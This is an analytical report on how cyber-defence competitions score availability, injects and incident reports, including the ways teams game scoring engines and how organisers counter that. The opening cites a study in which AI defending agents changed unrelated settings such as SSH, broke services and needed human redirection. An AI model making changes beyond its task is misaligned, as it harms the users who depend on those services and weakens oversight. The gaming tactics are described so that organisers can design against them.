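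A defender can often make a machine safer by removing a vulnerable function, but that counts as success only if nobody needed it.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured defence with and without a requirement to keep services available in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025). They ran 23 matches between teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, an online platform for practising hacking. Each team had to protect one vulnerable Linux machine while attacking its opponent's identical machine. One agent attacked and another defended, both using Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model that is now well behind the best. The defender had the administrator password for its machine, while the attacker knew only its target's address. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and a team could earn up to 200 points for availability.

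With two teams in each match, there were 46 results:

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defender fixed at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender also kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender also kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |

Without the availability requirement, defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). When the requirement was applied, defenders succeeded slightly less often than attackers, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.81). Both comparisons used the same matches and rules, and differed only in the definition of a successful defence.

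Balassone and colleagues' data are too imprecise to support their conclusion that attack and defence were close to equal once availability counted. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a 13.6-point advantage for defenders to a 22.3-point advantage for attackers, so either side could have been considerably better. The tasks also weren't equally hard, since only the defenders started with a password.

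The results are better evidence that fixing a vulnerability and keeping a service running are separate achievements. Balassone and colleagues report that defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the vulnerability, including SSH settings, and lost availability points as a result. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so even these results reflect some human help.

But the match results don't show that patching caused most of the outages. Of the 25 teams that fixed something, 11 (44%) kept full availability, compared with 14 of the 21 teams (67%) that fixed nothing. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few teams it could be chance, and a third of the teams that fixed nothing still lost availability points.

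The measure was also much stricter than CCDC's. A team with 175 of the 200 availability points failed the requirement, as did a team with none, whereas CCDC would give credit for the checks a team passed. As a share of the available points, average availability was 76% for teams that fixed something and 84% for teams that didn't, which narrows the gap from 23 percentage points to about 7.

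## How teams game the scoring, and the checks against it

A scoring engine tests only part of what a service does. Students who work out which part can earn the points while the rest is broken or switched off. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it.

Some ways of gaming the scoring are plainly cheating. Under national rule 9.3, officials may disqualify a student or penalise the team if the student modifies a system to "mislead the scoring engine into assessing a system or service as operational". The rule covers changes made "with or without intent", so officials presumably don't have to prove intent. Other cases are harder to judge because the student was trying to make the network safer.

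These are the main ways to pass the checks while users go without:

| What the team does | What the scoring engine records | What a user finds | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only the scoring engine | Passes | A refused connection | Send checks from addresses that attackers and users share |
| Runs a stub, a small program that imitates a service | The expected reply | Mail that never arrives | Complete a whole task and confirm the result |
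| Replaces a live website with saved pages | The expected page | No way to log in, search or buy | Log in and change something |
| Switches a service on only for checks | Passes | A service that is usually off | Check at unpredictable times |
| Disables functions that attackers might use | Passes | Work that employees can no longer do | Have people try to do that work |
| Restores old copies of servers automatically | Passes, perhaps after a short gap | Missing mail and orders | Add data during the event and look for it later |

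Teams that swap in prepared images at the start, or submit generic answers to injects, exploit the scoring in much the same way.

The best evidence that teams game the scoring comes from Locked Shields, a two-day exercise that NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn holds every year for specialists rather than students. Pihelgas (2019), in *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises*, reports that teams there have run stubs and replaced whole websites with saved pages. He treats selective answering and well-timed outages as risks to design against, but doesn't report catching any team using them.

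Locked Shields teams have more to gain from faking a service than CCDC teams do. A service with weight W and uptime U (between 0 and 1) earns W × W^(U−1) points. If W is 1,000 and the service is up 90% of the time, the team gets about 500 points, whereas a score proportional to uptime would give it 900. Pihelgas defends the steep penalty on the ground that companies commonly expect 99.9% uptime. That is reasonable, but the penalty also increases the reward for cheating. In this example, a stub that hid the outage would gain the team about 500 points, compared with 100 under proportional scoring.

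### Hiding the scoring engine

Locked Shields runs its checks with Nagios Core, a widely used monitoring program. With the default settings, the checks appeared in a team's web-server log under the program's name every 60 seconds, always from the same address. A team could let that address through the firewall and block everyone else, including the red team.

To make the scoring checks harder to recognize, Pihelgas made the web checks look like visits from an ordinary Firefox browser, changed the scoring server's addresses every five to ten minutes, and varied the time between checks from 40 to 55 seconds. The public checks came from the red team's networks, so a team that blocked those networks to keep attackers out would also fail those checks.

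The disguise left between 1% and 3% of the exercise without checks, because the monitoring program had to stop for seven or eight seconds at each change of address. A failed change could also have cut the scoring server off from the game, so Pihelgas added connection tests and a set of fixed addresses to fall back on.

Varying the interval mainly makes the scoring engine harder to spot in a log. It does little to stop a team that has spotted it from turning a service off between checks. The program adopted a new interval only when it restarted, so the checks were regular for several minutes at a time. Even if it had drawn a new interval after every check, such a team would have had 40 safe seconds after each one. With an average interval of 47.5 seconds, it could have kept the service off for 84% of the time and passed every check.

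To remove the safe period after a check, organisers would have to let the next check follow immediately. If check times don't depend on earlier ones, a service that is up a quarter of the time will pass about a quarter of its checks. But some teams would then get more checks than others, unless the organisers used one random schedule for everybody. Students might also wait longer to find out they had broken something.

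Teams can also recognise the scoring engine by the accounts it uses. The US Department of Energy's student contest has two accounts, SCORE1 and SCORE2, which teams may not modify, according to CyberForce Competition's *Overview, Rules, & Scoring* (2025). A team could keep those two working and neglect the rest. Checks that log in as a randomly chosen employee avoid this problem, but the organisers must then track every password change.

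Iowa State relies more on its rule against special treatment for the scanner. ISEAGE also applies this rule to heavy limits on how many requests other visitors can make. A team that breaks the rule gets no points for the affected services, and the competition director can take away points already earned. This is much easier than disguising the scanner, but somebody has to notice the violation.

### Testing a whole task

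A stub, which imitates a service without providing it, works because many checks look only for an open connection or the right greeting. Such checks will pass Netcat, a general tool for opening network connections, which can also accept a connection and send back a prepared reply. They will also pass Portspoof, which can make services appear to be running all over a machine. To catch a mail stub, the scoring engine has to send a message and then find it in the recipient's mailbox.

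Saved web pages are harder to catch because they contain the right text. The Mid-Atlantic check, which compares one returned page with the expected one, would probably pass a saved copy. Locked Shields uses Selenium, a program that controls a web browser, to log in to an online shop, look at a few items and put some in the cart. A saved copy fails this check because it has no working connection to the shop's database.

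Human checks don't necessarily stop a team from faking a working website. In 2025, volunteers at CyberForce Competition tested each team's site with 11 true-or-false questions, together worth 15% of the total score, which the organisers had published beforehand. A saved copy of a working site could pass nine of them. Eight cover whether the site loads and whether its colours, menu, pictures and text are right, and the ninth covers only whether a page shows one of two status messages.

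For one of the other two questions, the volunteer logs in as an ordinary user and checks that no "Admin" button appears. For the second, the volunteer logs in as an administrator and checks that two named accounts still have administrator rights. These are the most useful questions in the survey because they test both whether the site works and whether users have the correct permissions.

Longer tasks can fail for reasons unrelated to the team's work. A test purchase, for example, depends on the web server, the database, the login system and the item still being in the shop. The organisers also have to write and test a separate script for each application.

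A good check should also let teams improve their security without losing points. Iowa State's contest falls short of this. ISEAGE allows only password logins for the accounts it checks over SSH, so a team that switched those accounts to cryptographic keys or required a second proof of identity would fail the check. The rules also warn that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors, may interfere with the scanner.

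A check should give the same result under the same conditions, or students can't learn from a failure. Organisers can still make checks unpredictable by choosing the time, account and page at random while keeping the correct outcome fixed. A student who sees that an employee couldn't download a file can then try the same download and find the fault.

### Security measures that stop people working

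Students can break parts of a system that the scoring engine doesn't check, without faking a service. They might delete command-line tools, block name lookups, or remove the browser and email program from an employee's workstation. Attackers use all of these, so removing them makes an intrusion harder. The scoring engine still records a pass because the website loads.

Overly protective measures by defenders may be a bigger problem than deliberate trickery. *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (2022), a case study of Locked Shields by people who helped run it, attributes most lost uptime to such measures. The red team usually leaves attacks on availability until the last stages, so the defenders are more likely to have caused an earlier outage themselves. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on the organisers' experience rather than a published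 count of outages.

NCCDC bans student-written tools that "deliberately break expected functionality and operations of team systems", such as the script mentioned earlier that takes the command line away from every Linux user. The ban appears among the rules for team-written software, so it may not cover a student who types the same commands by hand. The student's team would still be responsible for any checks it failed as a result.

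Some damage takes too long to appear during a competition. A student might switch off scheduled tasks because attackers use them to restart their programs. The server may run well for the eight hours of the competition, but in a real company its logs would eventually fill the disk and its security certificates would expire.

Organisers can speed up the consequences of neglected maintenance. They could install a program that fills the disk in an afternoon unless a scheduled task clears the old logs, or a certificate that expires on the second day. Teams would then suffer the consequences without a judge having to look for them. These traps would need careful preparation, because a badly tested one could bring down the servers of teams that did nothing wrong.

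### Automatic rollback

A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine's state. A team that takes one after securing a server can undo a later intrusion by restoring the snapshot, and a script can do this at every alarm or every half hour. The students may never learn how the attacker got in, and they may also erase the evidence.

The CyberForce Competition limits teams to two snapshot restorations per machine per hour and deducts 150 points for reverting to the original image. The limit stops constant rollback, but a team with six machines could still restore each of them every 30 minutes, for a total of 96 restorations over eight hours without losing points.

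Organisers can discourage this by penalising teams for losing users' files, as Iowa State does by deducting usability points. ISEAGE also requires teams to back up user data at least every 30 minutes. Officials don't accept snapshots as backups and may disable snapshots during the attacks. A team can still restore a damaged server, but it then has to restore the users' recent work as well.

Real companies also rebuild servers automatically. They can do this safely because they store customer data elsewhere and investigate what went wrong. In CCDC, point deductions for recovery discourage frequent rebuilds, but they don't measure whether the team stored its data elsewhere or investigated the failure.

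### What people notice, and how much they can check

An automated check tests only what its author thought of. A person who uploads a file and then can't open it will notice the problem, even if nobody wrote a test for file permissions. People also notice confusing instructions, slow pages and broken links.

In Locked Shields, volunteers play the users and regularly try a list of tasks on every team's network. When something doesn't work, they open a support ticket, and the team loses more points the longer the ticket stays unresolved. According to *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises*, officials can also penalise a team for a dummy service that satisfies the automated checks.

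At Iowa State, human and automated checks each count for 20% of the score. Volunteers with varying technical skill do the human checks. They follow instructions written by the team and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given employee can log in to a server. Yes-or-no answers leave less room for one volunteer to be stricter than another.

People can't test services manually very often, though. In 2018, each Locked Shields team had 1,425 services, and the scoring servers tested each one at least once a minute. At one minute per service, a person would need almost 24 hours to test one team's network once.

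ISEAGE schedules only two to four full usability checks per event, plus some smaller ones. If a fault stops employees from working for two hours of an eight-hour competition, two full checks at random times would both miss it 56% of the time, and four would all miss it 32% of the time. A team whose fault happens to coincide with a full check also loses a lot. If the full checks decided the whole usability score, each would be worth 5% to 10% of the total, compared with about 0.2% for each round of automated scans run at five-minute intervals.

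The Northeast employee checks described earlier are much smaller. Each check tests one employee's account on one system, and NECCDL deducts five points for a failure. If a student disabled 30 of 40 accounts, as in the earlier example, the team would fail three-quarters of the checks and lose an average of 3.75 points per check. Over ten checks, it would lose slightly more than the 30 points deducted for a first server rebuild.

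If only one of the 40 employees is unable to use one of 15 systems, each check has a 1 in 600 chance of finding the problem. The Northeast method is therefore good at finding widespread lockouts but will nearly always miss isolated ones. Its effect on teams' behavior also depends on how many checks they expect, because a team might accept losing five points a few times to keep an intruder out.

Human scoring is also harder for teams to understand. Magill complains that the national competition changed its scoring to prevent "gamification" and that the orange-team category "felt like a black void of scoring". He would prefer more detailed scoring with live updates and praises CyberForce for its clear criteria. Magill was a competitor who had been disappointed at nationals, but Locked Shields participants also listed clarity and transparency among their main concerns about scoring.

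Organisers have some reason to withhold details, as the CyberForce website survey shows. They could sensibly publish what employees must be able to do and how much each part is worth, but keep secret when each check happens and which employee it uses. Teams could then prepare for the work without tailoring their preparation to a particular check.

### Telling hardening from gaming

Teams may avoid good ways to harden a system (make it more difficult to attack) if they can't tell which changes officials will accept. Magill says that at nationals after 2024 his team considered measures that the red team later recommended, but didn't use them for fear of a penalty.

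A useful test of a change is whether a competent operations team would make it on a similar company network, and whether employees, administrators and the people who investigate attacks could still do their jobs afterward. A change that fails either part is gaming or bad practice.

A student might remove employees' command-line access on a mail server. Companies often do this because people who only read email there don't need to run commands, so the change passes the first part of the test. It passes the second part if the student first checks who uses the command line and leaves the administrators' access alone. If the server also handles file transfers, the student has to test those too, since some file-transfer programs reject users who have no valid command line. Removing access from every account without checking fails both parts, and a script that did so would break the national rule.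 At Iowa State, even the careful change could lose points on a server that offers SSH, because ordinary users must be able to run simple commands there.

Switching off IPv6 is less clear-cut. Many networks run this newer system of internet addresses alongside the older IPv4, and administrators sometimes forget to write firewall rules for it, which gives attackers a way in. Blocking IPv6 is ordinary hardening on a network where nobody uses it. The 2025 Mid-Atlantic packet listed only IPv4 addresses, so a team there could reasonably have blocked IPv6 at the firewall. Switching it off on the Windows servers would have been riskier, because Microsoft warns that some parts of Windows may stop working. In Locked Shields, blocking IPv6 would fail the second part of the test, because teams there have to provide services over both systems.

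## Business injects

An inject is a business task with a deadline, written as if someone at the fictional company needed it done. In the Northeast competition, it may look like a message from a manager, a work order for a project or a ticket about something broken. The smallest injects, such as resetting one employee's password, take a minute or two. Others, such as setting up remote access for staff, are full projects.

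### Kinds of inject

Full texts of injects are hard to find. The national rules printed in the Northeast regional's packet required injects and scoring sheets to stay in the competition area (NECCDC, 2015), and National CyberWatch Center forbids Mid-Atlantic participants from publishing details of the event. However, a web page that Minnesota State Community and Technical College has kept since 2015 lists a file of injects from November 2020, and NECCDL publishes the titles and average marks of its regional injects. National CyberWatch Center's guide for new teams also lists 17 tasks from past events. All the examples below come from that guide except the fact sheet, which was a Northeast inject in 2024.

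| Kind | Example | What a grader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Rules for employees' use of social networking sites | Only the text, unless the policy has to match the network |
| Inventory or audit | A report on the strength of the company's passwords | The report against the machines |
| New or changed service | A live chat function on the company's website | Whether it works |
| Forensic question | What one user did, according to the system logs | The answer against what really happened |
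| Briefing | A fact sheet for the media | Accuracy, and whether an outsider could follow it |

Many injects combine two of these. A team that installs a new service usually has to write a report on it too, and a forensic question may end with a summary for the chief executive.

A few injects take place in person. At the 2024 Northeast regional, someone playing a news reporter visited the teams. Afterwards, NECCDL told the students that few of them had put up any barrier to her entry and that she had probably seen confidential information. However, no team let her plug in a USB stick.

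### From release to grade

NECCDL's *Regionals Debrief* (2026) reports that one of the 14 injects at the 2026 Northeast regional was an audit of access control lists in Active Directory. These lists record who may read or change each account, group or setting. An ordinary account with the right to reset an administrator's password is as dangerous as an administrator's account, and such rights are easy to overlook.

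Suppose officials release this inject at 11:00 in Google Classroom, the Northeast's portal, with a deadline of noon. The request may not specify what the team should hand in, because NECCDL expects students to interpret it as employees would. Students who are unsure can ask the moderator in their room to pass a question to the white team.

The students then find the excessive rights, remove them and collect evidence, such as screenshots from before and after the change. If the request mentions an executive summary, they have to write one that a manager can understand. They must also leave out anything that identifies them, including in any usernames and passwords the document shows, presumably so that graders can't recognise their college.

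NECCDL gives no credit for late injects, even those only a minute late. It warns that the Google Classroom clock may differ from the clock on a team's own machines and that submissions can lag. *Inject Playbook*, an anonymous training guide, recommends submitting two or three minutes early.

The senior members of the white team grade the answers. They mark some injects objectively, giving a team points for each condition it meets. For others, they rank the teams' answers against each other. Harder and longer tasks are worth more, but NECCDL doesn't disclose the value of any inject, so a team with time for only one of two tasks has to guess which is worth more.

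The Mid-Atlantic qualifier let teams withdraw a bad answer and send another, up to a limit, while an inject was still open. The National CyberWatch Center divided some tasks into parts with separate points and said that a task might indicate how important it was.

### How injects affect defence

The most obvious effect of an inject is that a student writing a report isn't reading logs. An inject can also change the network the team is defending.

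Two related tasks in the CyberWatch guide require the team to open a file-transfer service (FTP) for two hours, with a specified username and password, and then to close it. Standard FTP sends passwords unencrypted, so anyone who can read the traffic can log in. A careful team would limit the account to one folder, accept connections only from the expected address, watch the log and set a timer for the closure. A team that just switches the service on makes the red team's work easier, and if it forgets the second task, the service stays open all day.

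Injects can also change which services are scored. In the 2015 Northeast regional, officials could use them to add services to the scored list or remove services from it. The scoring engine then tested each added service, and the red team could attack it.

A team that executes an inject badly can therefore lose points twice, on the inject and on uptime. Magill recalls that on the first day of the 2024 national final his team made mistakes on some of the technical injects, which lowered its uptime compared with the other teams. Defensive measures can also interfere with injects. One competitor in the CyberWatch guide describes a firewall that blocked the team's own outgoing traffic, so the students couldn't update the software that an inject required.

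Injects also test how well students know the systems they have inherited. A team can keep a website running for hours without knowing which database it uses, but it needs to know that to answer a question about where the company stores customer records. Teams at the Northeast regionals averaged 34% in 2024 and 43% in 2026 on an inject called "Preliminary Assessment". In 2026, the moderators who sat with the teams named documentation and inventory among the things students should improve.

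### Requests a team should refuse

In its 2026 advice on injects, NECCDL warned, "Not everything that anyone asks for is ok". It had given students similar advice in January, in *Info Session #2* (2026), and repeated it after the regional in March.

According to the CyberWatch guide, a team that doesn't attempt a task receives a penalty, and the company may even "fire" some of its members. If the chief executive asks for something dangerous, the captain is supposed to explain in plain language how it could harm the business and propose a safer way to get the same result. This is a good test of a skill that security staff need, but it makes the team's score depend partly on how persuasive its captain is.

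Montreat College (2024) included some malicious requests among the 15 injects in a class competition and gave students a "justification form" for refusing requests that were illegal, unethical or against company policy.

At Iowa State, injects are called anomalies and make up 15% of the score. Teams can decline most anomalies, but they get no points for those they decline. ISEAGE leaves each team to decide whether a request, such as a user asking for administrator access, is worth the risk.

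A team should accept a request if the points it would earn outweigh the points it expects to lose. Suppose there are ten anomalies, each worth 1.5% of the total score, and 20 flags (the files that stand for company data), each worth 1%. A user asks for administrator access to a server that holds two flags. The team gives up 1.5% if it refuses and risks 2% if it accepts, so it should accept unless it thinks the chance of losing both flags is above 75%. ISEAGE also returns up to half the points for a lost flag if the team explains the attack well. If the team were sure of recovering half, it would risk only 1% and should accept even if it expected to lose both flags.

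Few companies would accept those odds. ISEAGE partly corrects for this with a category, worth up to 4% of the total, in which the red team judges, among other things, whether each team set realistic limits on user accounts. Giving points for a well-argued refusal would be more direct. Organisers would then have to include enough legitimate requests that teams couldn't gain by refusing everything.

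### Dividing eight people

Montreat sent some of its injects in groups to see whether students would divide the work. For example, a team with a captain, a student who mainly writes, and six administrators might receive four injects at 11:00, all due at noon.

Two of the four injects are policies, which each take 40 minutes to write, plus ten minutes of an administrator's time to explain how the system works now. The other two are technical changes, which each take an administrator 40 minutes, followed by 15 minutes for someone to write up the result.

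The captain and the writer take one policy each, and two administrators start on the technical changes. Two more answer the writers' questions.

| Minutes after release | Writing | Making changes | Answering questions | Defending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10–40 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 40–55 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 55–60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The injects take 210 of the team's 480 person-minutes, or 44%. For the first ten minutes only two students are watching the network, and for almost an hour the captain is writing instead of coordinating. The plan has only five minutes to spare, so if one technical change takes ten minutes longer than expected, its report will be five minutes late and earn nothing. The writer should start the report while the administrator is still working and paste in the evidence as it arrives.

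If a service fails while the administrator who knows it best is working on an inject, the team must decide whether that student should stop to repair it. In the Northeast, injects and services each make up half the points a team can earn. If an eight-hour day has 16 equal injects, each is worth about 3.1% of the total, and finishing one at an average mark of 38% earns about 1.2%. If there are ten equal services, leaving one down for 40 minutes loses the team about 0.4%.

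The team should finish the inject unless the failure has taken down about three services or the outage is long enough to bring a service-level penalty. If the failure is an intrusion, the team should deal with it first, because an attacker left undisturbed for 40 minutes may reach other machines. The four students defending the network at that point therefore need to be able to tell an ordinary fault from an attack.

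*Inject Playbook* instead suggests that when a deadline is only 15 minutes away, everyone should drop what they are doing and help if necessary. That is rarely sensible, since eight people can't write one short policy much faster than two, and nobody would be defending the network. Its advice to assign each inject to one person, display a timer and check progress halfway through is better. In 2024, the Northeast moderators noticed the same habits in the best teams, which had clear roles and a leader who delegated tasks and regularly asked about deadlines.

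### What the grades measure

At the 2026 Northeast regional, ten teams submitted 115 of 130 injects (88%), excluding an exit survey, but the average mark was only 38%, counting each inject equally. The average was also 38% at the 2024 regional, which had 18 injects apart from its survey.

The lowest average mark in 2026 was 9%, for an inject called "Exposed Prometheus". Prometheus is a program for monitoring other systems, and the title suggests that outsiders could reach it. Six of the ten teams completed the task. They averaged only 15% even if NECCDL counted the other four teams as zeros.

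A low average could mean that the tasks were hard, that the students answered badly or that the graders were strict. Ranked grading makes the average even harder to interpret. If the best of ten answers earns 100% and each place below it earns ten points less, the average will be 55% whether all the answers are excellent or all are poor. NECCDL doesn't identify which injects it ranked, so the averages are weak evidence of the students' ability.

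Students probably lost some marks for reasons that had little to do with security. In 2024, NECCDL's first piece of advice to them was to read the question. In 2026, it again told them to reread the instructions, include a summary when the request called for one and submit the right evidence. A student who fixes a server but sends the wrong screenshot may get the same mark as one who never fixed it. Reading a request properly is part of the job, but a researcher couldn't tell from the mark alone whether the server was safe.

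Grading also requires judgement, and two experienced graders might disagree about whether a summary is too technical or a password policy too strict. If the same person grades every team's answer to an inject, a harsh grader lowers all the marks and the order stays much the same. Differences in taste are harder to deal with, though organisers can write a marking scheme beforehand and have two people mark each answer independently. Having a second marker doubles the work for volunteers who have to finish during the event.

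### Generic and AI-written answers

Students can write a decent password policy months ahead, without ever logging in to the company's network. In *Conquering Goliath as a CCDC Blue Teamer*, ap3x advises teams to record every inject they receive and practise on them, because they are likely to see the same ones again. This is sensible preparation, and a template with headings gives a team more time for the content, but using ready-made content as well is a problem.

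AI makes ready-made content available to every team, including those with no archive of old injects. Organisers haven't treated all use of AI as cheating. In 2024, the Northeast moderators listed effective use of AI, for tasks such as explaining error messages and writing short scripts, among the strengths of the best teams. Magill writes that blue teams at the 2026 national final had AI that could chat but couldn't act on their systems. A chat assistant can still write a policy or a press statement, so it affects written injects most.

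Organisers can do more by changing the task than by trying to detect AI-written text, since detectors make mistakes and a student can rewrite the answer in a few minutes. Writing a password policy is one example of a task they could change.

Injects could first require facts from the team's own network. For an inject about a new policy, students would have to list the accounts that break it and explain which ones the company can't change yet. A generic answer would lack this list, and an invented list wouldn't match the machines. Because every team starts with the same network, a grader can start with one answer key, but would need to allow for accounts that each team or its attackers had added or removed.

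An hour later, a second inject could require the team to enforce its policy. Students who had promised 20-character passwords and a second proof of identity for every employee would then have to deliver them without locking anybody out. The Northeast regional competition used a similar sequence in 2024, with a three-part inject about an account for an external auditor. Teams averaged 41%, 47% and 23% on the three parts. The third part may simply have been harder, but if each part depended on the one before, some teams may have lost points because of an earlier mistake. Organisers can avoid this by giving teams that failed the first part a working version to continue from.

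Finally, graders could ask for proof that the policy is in force. A screenshot is weak proof because a team can switch a setting on, take the screenshot and switch it off again. Having an official try to set a forbidden password later in the day is more reliable.

These changes ensure that a person or an AI agent has examined the real network before the team gets the marks, but they don't stop students from using AI. Students could paste a list of accounts into a chatbot and have it write the whole report, and an AI agent with access to the machines could collect the list too. Organisers who want to know what the students themselves understand will have to ask them in person, as the chief executive sometimes does.

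### Realistic pressure or paperwork

The argument for injects is that companies keep working during an attack. Employees still need accounts and managers still want reports, and the staff who provide them are also fighting the intruder. A contest without injects would reward teams that freeze the network and refuse all changes. Injects also test whether technical people can explain their work. According to the CyberWatch guide, the chief executive should be able to scan a report and see what the team has done, what it hasn't done, how the unfinished work affects the business and what happens next.

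Magill fears that vaguer scoring is turning the national final from a cybersecurity competition into something closer to "IT/business". If half the available points come from injects, a team of good writers could finish ahead of a team that kept the attackers out.

Published inject titles from the Northeast suggest that this is less of a problem there than it sounds. Of the 13 graded injects in 2026, ten named a particular technology, such as Active Directory or the pfSense firewall, and most of those seem to have required work on the systems. In 2024, three injects were clearly writing tasks: the password policy, an emergency patching policy and the media fact sheet. Teams averaged 46% on those and 36% on the other 15. Writing may have been a slightly easier way to earn marks, but three tasks are too few to be sure, and the titles don't show how much writing the other injects involved.

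Magill's objection is strongest for policies that nobody has to apply. A student who writes social media rules during an intrusion is under time pressure, but at most companies the manager would agree to wait until the next day. CCDC teams can't negotiate deadlines because every team needs the same ones. Tasks like restoring an employee's access or tracing a stolen file create the same pressure, and a company would need them done that day.

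## Red-team penalties and incident reports

After breaking into a blue team's systems, an attacker submits a finding, which describes the access they gained and gives evidence for it. The officials deduct points from the blue team (the red-team penalty) only after they accept the finding. The students may then recover points by writing an incident report that explains the attack correctly.

### From intrusion to penalty

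According to *Red Teaming at NCCDC 2018* (2018), a blog post by a member of the national red team, attackers at that year's national final had to prove access by setting a flag on each machine they broke into. Software on the machine verified that they still had access. Attackers still planted flags at the 2026 final. In *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals*, an attacker's account of the event, qweary (2026) reports that a scheduled task on one server kept two flag files in place until the last second.

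The size of the deduction depends on what the attacker obtained. The guide for new teams from National CyberWatch Center reprints the amounts used at the 2012 Mid-Atlantic event:

| What the attacker obtained | Points deducted |
|---|---:|
| Administrator access to a system | 100 |
| An ordinary user's access to a system | 25 |
| Usernames and passwords, encrypted or not | 50 |
| Sensitive files, such as settings or company data | 25 |
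| Customers' credit card numbers | 50 |
| Customers' names, addresses and card numbers | 200 |
| Encrypted customer data | 25 |

The list is old, and the penalties have probably changed. But neither the 2025 Mid-Atlantic packet nor the 2026 Northeast packet contains a similar list, so this one remains the best public guide to how CCDC organisers weigh different intrusions.

In 2012, officials counted each method of attack once per system. An attacker who regained administrator access by the same method half an hour later added no penalty, but a second attacker who got into the same machine by a different method did. If one attack gave both user and administrator access, only the administrator access counted. Stolen data carried a separate penalty, so a team lost 150 points if an attacker gained administrator access (100) and copied the password file (50).

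Under these rules, one default password left on ten servers could lose a team 1,000 points, because each server counted separately. If an attacker stole a customer database, encryption reduced the penalty for the data from 200 points to 25, unless the attacker also found the key.

Attackers know the penalty for each finding and plan accordingly. In Cobalt Strike's *National CCDC Red Team Fair and Balanced* (2013), a red-team member writes that there was no point in repeatedly breaking into systems the same way. Instead, the attackers looked for credit card numbers and, when they could, published them on the victim company's website, which led to one of the largest deductions available.

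Once red teams have stolen all the data they can, they try to stop the scoring engine from reaching the services, according to a Cobalt Strike post. At the 2012 national final, officials deducted 50 points each time a service failed six checks in a row. A team could therefore keep losing points to an intrusion for hours after officials had scored the break-in itself.

### What an incident report must contain

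Under national rule 9.4, NCCDC requires three things in an incident report:

- A description of what happened, including the source and destination addresses, the times, any passwords cracked, the access obtained and the damage done.
- A discussion of what the attack affected.
- A plan for repairing it.

A thorough report that correctly identifies and deals with a successful attack "may reduce" the penalty for that attack. Incomplete or vague reports earn no partial points. NECCDL's *2015 NECCDC Team Packet* used the same wording.

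Students in the Northeast competition can use NECCDL's *NECCDC Incident Response Form*, a template with spaces for the method of attack, the affected systems, users and records, the root cause, the action taken and the lessons learned. It also has a space for an executive summary, which NECCDL says should use terms that the students' grandparents would understand.

NECCDL's *Sample IR Report* consists of such a summary. It describes an attacker who gained administrator access to the server that manages the company's user accounts and installed software that can keep rebooting it. The summary explains why the server matters and what the attacker could have done with it, and says that the team has found no evidence of stolen data so far. But it contains no network addresses and doesn't explain how the attacker got in, so a team would probably also need to complete the technical parts of the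 form to satisfy rule 9.4.

Students who find an attacker's shell (a program that lets someone run commands on the machine) tend to delete it at once, destroying evidence they need. A red-team member quoted in the National CyberWatch Center guide advises them to study it first, because it may reveal where the attack came from or how it worked.

Investigating the cause of an incident also helps a team defend its network. At the 2016 national final, teams often restored a machine to get its service back without fixing the weakness. *Red Teaming at NCCDC 2016* (2016), an account by one of the attackers, describes how the red team then broke into the same machines again and shut down the services. The attacker believed these teams lost far more uptime than they would have by stopping to investigate.

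Teams can struggle to tell whether something is an attack. The same attacker controlled Windows machines through Salt, an ordinary tool for managing many computers. The students noticed Salt and investigated it but left it running for much of the competition, apparently because they couldn't tell whether it belonged to the company. A team that had listed its software in the first hour would have had a better chance of recognising the intrusion.

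The opposite mistake is to report something harmless. NECCDL warns students about "bogus incidents", especially reports about the scoring engine, whose regular connections can look suspicious. It also tells them to consider whether they caused the problem.

### Three ways to score reports

Organisers differ in how much a good report can earn and in what happens to a bad one:

| | Northeast, 2026 | Mid-Atlantic qualifier, 2025 | Iowa State |
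|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an intrusion | Deduction from the team's points | Counts within a 10–20% share of the score | 100 points off for each flag captured or planted |
| Effect of a good report | Team can recover the lost points | Marks for clarity, thoroughness and accuracy | Up to 50 points back per flag |
| Effect of a very bad report | May add to the penalty | May receive a negative score | Nothing back |
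| Are reports compulsory? | No | Yes, for every attack detected | No |

In the Northeast, NECCDL limits the total penalty to half the points a team could earn, and teams can recover the points lost to a particular attack by reporting it accurately. It advises teams to submit only reports they are confident in. In 2015, the region instead allotted 20% of the score to incident response and red-team activity, similar to the present Mid-Atlantic scheme.

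For the 2025 Mid-Atlantic qualifier, National CyberWatch Center combined exploitation and incident response in one part of the score. Officials could give negative marks for frivolous, unnecessary or excessive communication. The packet doesn't include the split between keeping attackers out and reporting intrusions. If much of the score for this part depends on reports, a team that suffered several intrusions and described them well could outscore a team that had nothing to report.

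At Iowa State, ISEAGE has the red team grade each explanation. The attackers know what they did, so they can judge whether an explanation is accurate, but they also decide how many points their opponents recover. Teams can earn another 5% of the total score by submitting a summary of intrusions every two hours.

In the Northeast, a team that suffers an intrusion and explains it perfectly can end up level with a team that had no intrusions. At Iowa State it would still be behind, because it recovers at most half the value of each lost flag. Iowa State therefore gives more weight to preventing intrusions, relative to understanding them, than the Northeast does.

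The possible extra penalty affects whether an unsure team should submit a report. Suppose a Northeast team has lost 150 points. It will recover all of them if its report is right and lose another 50 if the report is badly wrong. (NECCDL doesn't publish the real amount.) The team should submit the report if it thinks it has more than a 25% chance of being right. At Iowa State, a team with a wrong explanation loses only the time spent writing it, so even a guess is worth submitting.

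CCDC teams see no running totals, so a student in the Northeast could spend half an hour explaining an intrusion without knowing that no attacker had submitted a finding for it and there was no penalty to reduce. The same report could still earn points in the Mid-Atlantic.

### One intrusion and three reports

Suppose an attacker logs in to the online shop's server at 10:05 with the default administrator password, and by 10:20 has copied the password file and an unencrypted database of customers' names, addresses and card numbers. Under the 2012 Mid-Atlantic rules, the team loses 100 points for the administrator access, 50 for the password file and 200 for the customer data, or 350 in total, assuming that officials don't also count the card numbers separately.

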